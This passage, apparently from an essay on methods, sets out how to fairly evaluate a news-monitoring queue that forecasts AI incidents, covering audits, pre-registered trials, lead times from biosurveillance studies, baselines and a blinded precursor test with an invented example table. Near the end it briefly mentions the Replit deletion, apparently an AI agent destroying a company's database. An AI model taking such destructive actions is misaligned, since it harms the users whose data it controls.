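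The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every incident. If the reviewer catches only 70%, the limit after 300 items rises from 1% to about 1.4%. A team can estimate the share the reviewer catches by adding known incidents to the sample. It should also mix the audit items with flagged ones, so that the reviewer doesn't expect to find nothing.

Auditing forecasts takes more work because reading a rejected article doesn't show what happened afterwards. The team would have to randomly sample company-weeks without an alert and search forums, court filings and company statements for incidents that followed. That search could also find incidents missing from the outcome record.

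### A fair trial

Before relying on the queue, a project should test it on events that haven't happened yet. As with EMBERS, the project should send its forecasts in advance to an outside party, such as a database editor or a university, for scoring.

The log should include every company-week, even those without an alert, because the false positive rate depends on them. It should also include the software version, so an evaluator can compare results before and after a change like the new date program that made EMBERS miss protests in Brazil.

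All training data must be older than the test period. An incident database must be a copy saved before the trial, because editors keep adding old incidents. A language model's training data may also include news of the incidents in the test. A live trial avoids this problem, but for a test on past events, the model's training must have ended before the first test incident.

Lead time should be measured to the event itself, because a system can detect an event before the official report without having predicted it. Studies of outbreak monitoring show the difference. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* compared seven systems on cases of bird flu. Each found between 38% and 72% of the cases before official notification, and together they found 93%, on average 10.2 days before the official reports. In *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in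 Epidemic Intelligence*, six systems found 84 of 86 events before a French weekly bulletin published them.

The results look much worse when researchers measure from the start of an outbreak. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, HealthMap and EIOS detected only 22 of 238 outbreaks within two weeks of their onset. In 15 of the 24 countries, an outbreak was typically more than half over by the time EIOS detected it. The studies covered different outbreaks, so the choice of date doesn't account for the whole gap. But a system can detect an outbreak well before the official report and still be too late to help contain it. When the date of an AI incident is unknown, evaluators could give the shortest and longest possible lead times, and leave the incident out of the average if the range is too wide.

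The queue should also have to beat a baseline forecast based on recent incident rates. For each month of the trial, the baseline would issue as many alerts as the model, choosing the companies with the most incidents over the past year. If the model does no better, the news has not improved the forecasts, although the articles might still help an analyst understand them.

The trial should also test whether the ranking helps analysts. The German comparison had one person screen the usual list while another screened the large one, so any difference in what they noticed could have come from the person or the list. A better design would give several analysts the same articles and the same number of hours. Each week, a random half would see the ranked list and the others would see the newest articles first. Over 12 weeks, every analyst would use both lists. The evaluators would compare how many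 real incidents and useful warnings the analysts found per hour with each list, and how many they missed.

To test whether analysts rely too much on the ranking, evaluators could place some irrelevant articles near the top of the list. If analysts accept these more often than colleagues who see the same articles in date order, they are trusting the ranking too much.

The evaluators also need to estimate how many incidents everyone missed. Suppose two analysts work separately, one finds 12 incidents, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second analyst found eight of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If that analyst finds two thirds of all incidents, there are about 15 in total. The pair found 14, so they missed about one. This estimate will be too low if both analysts tend to miss the same difficult cases, so it can't replace the random audit.

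A few months should be enough to learn whether the ranking saves time, since analysts handle many articles each day. Judging the value of the forecasts will take much longer. Even the German comparison couldn't show which of its two lists had better coverage. The lists covered 15 and 16 of only 20 signals, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. For rare events, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends reporting precision, false alerts, misses, alerts per item tested and review time, since overall accuracy can be high even when alerts overwhelm reviewers.

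### Testing the candidate precursors

A successful trial could still leave the candidate precursors untested. Unlike the case studies by Ning and colleagues, a fair test would include periods that led to nothing and would hide the outcomes from the people judging the articles:

1. For each incident, take the ten highest-ranked articles from the 30 days before it happened.
2. Find a comparison period for the same product, with similar levels of use and press coverage, that no recorded incident followed within 30 days. Take its ten highest-ranked articles too.
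3. Remove dates and other details that would give away the outcome, and shuffle the sets.
4. Have two people who don't know which sets came before incidents decide independently whether each set contains a specific warning, and settle any disagreements before revealing the answers.

Matching on press coverage is essential, because without it a model that simply favoured companies in the news would appear to have found precursors. The cut-off also has to be the date of the incident. If evaluators used the date of the first report, the sets could include articles about trouble the incident had caused.

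Here is an invented result for 40 incidents, each paired with one comparison period:

| | Warning in comparison period | No warning in comparison period |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning before incident** | 6 pairs | 18 pairs |
| **No warning before incident** | 4 pairs | 12 pairs |

The reviewers saw a warning before 24 of the 40 incidents and in 10 of the 40 comparison periods. Only the 22 pairs with different verdicts are useful for testing whether the articles distinguish the two kinds of period. In 18 of these pairs, the reviewers saw a warning only before the incident, and in the other 4 they saw one only in the comparison period. If the articles carried no information, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time, so this would be good evidence of real warning signs.

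It would not make those signs reliable enough to act on alone. Reviewers saw a warning before 60% of incidents and in 25% of comparison periods. If an incident follows 1% of all periods, a warning raises the probability of an incident to only about 2.4%.

With a dozen incidents, the test could detect only very strong signs. If the verdicts differed in six pairs, all six would have to favour the period before the incident for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Unrecorded incidents would make detection harder still, because genuine warnings in some comparison periods would count as false alarms.

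Reviewers may also recognise a famous case. Anyone who remembers the Replit deletion would know what a set of complaints about Replit's database led to, even without the dates, and a language model acting as reviewer might know it from its training data. Little-known incidents and incidents that happened after the model's training ended are better for this test.

To test the ranking itself, reviewers would also judge ten articles picked at random from the same 30 days for each incident. If they find warnings in the random articles as often as in the top-ranked ones, the model may have detected a troubled period, but its ranking hasn't helped the analyst find the articles that explain why.
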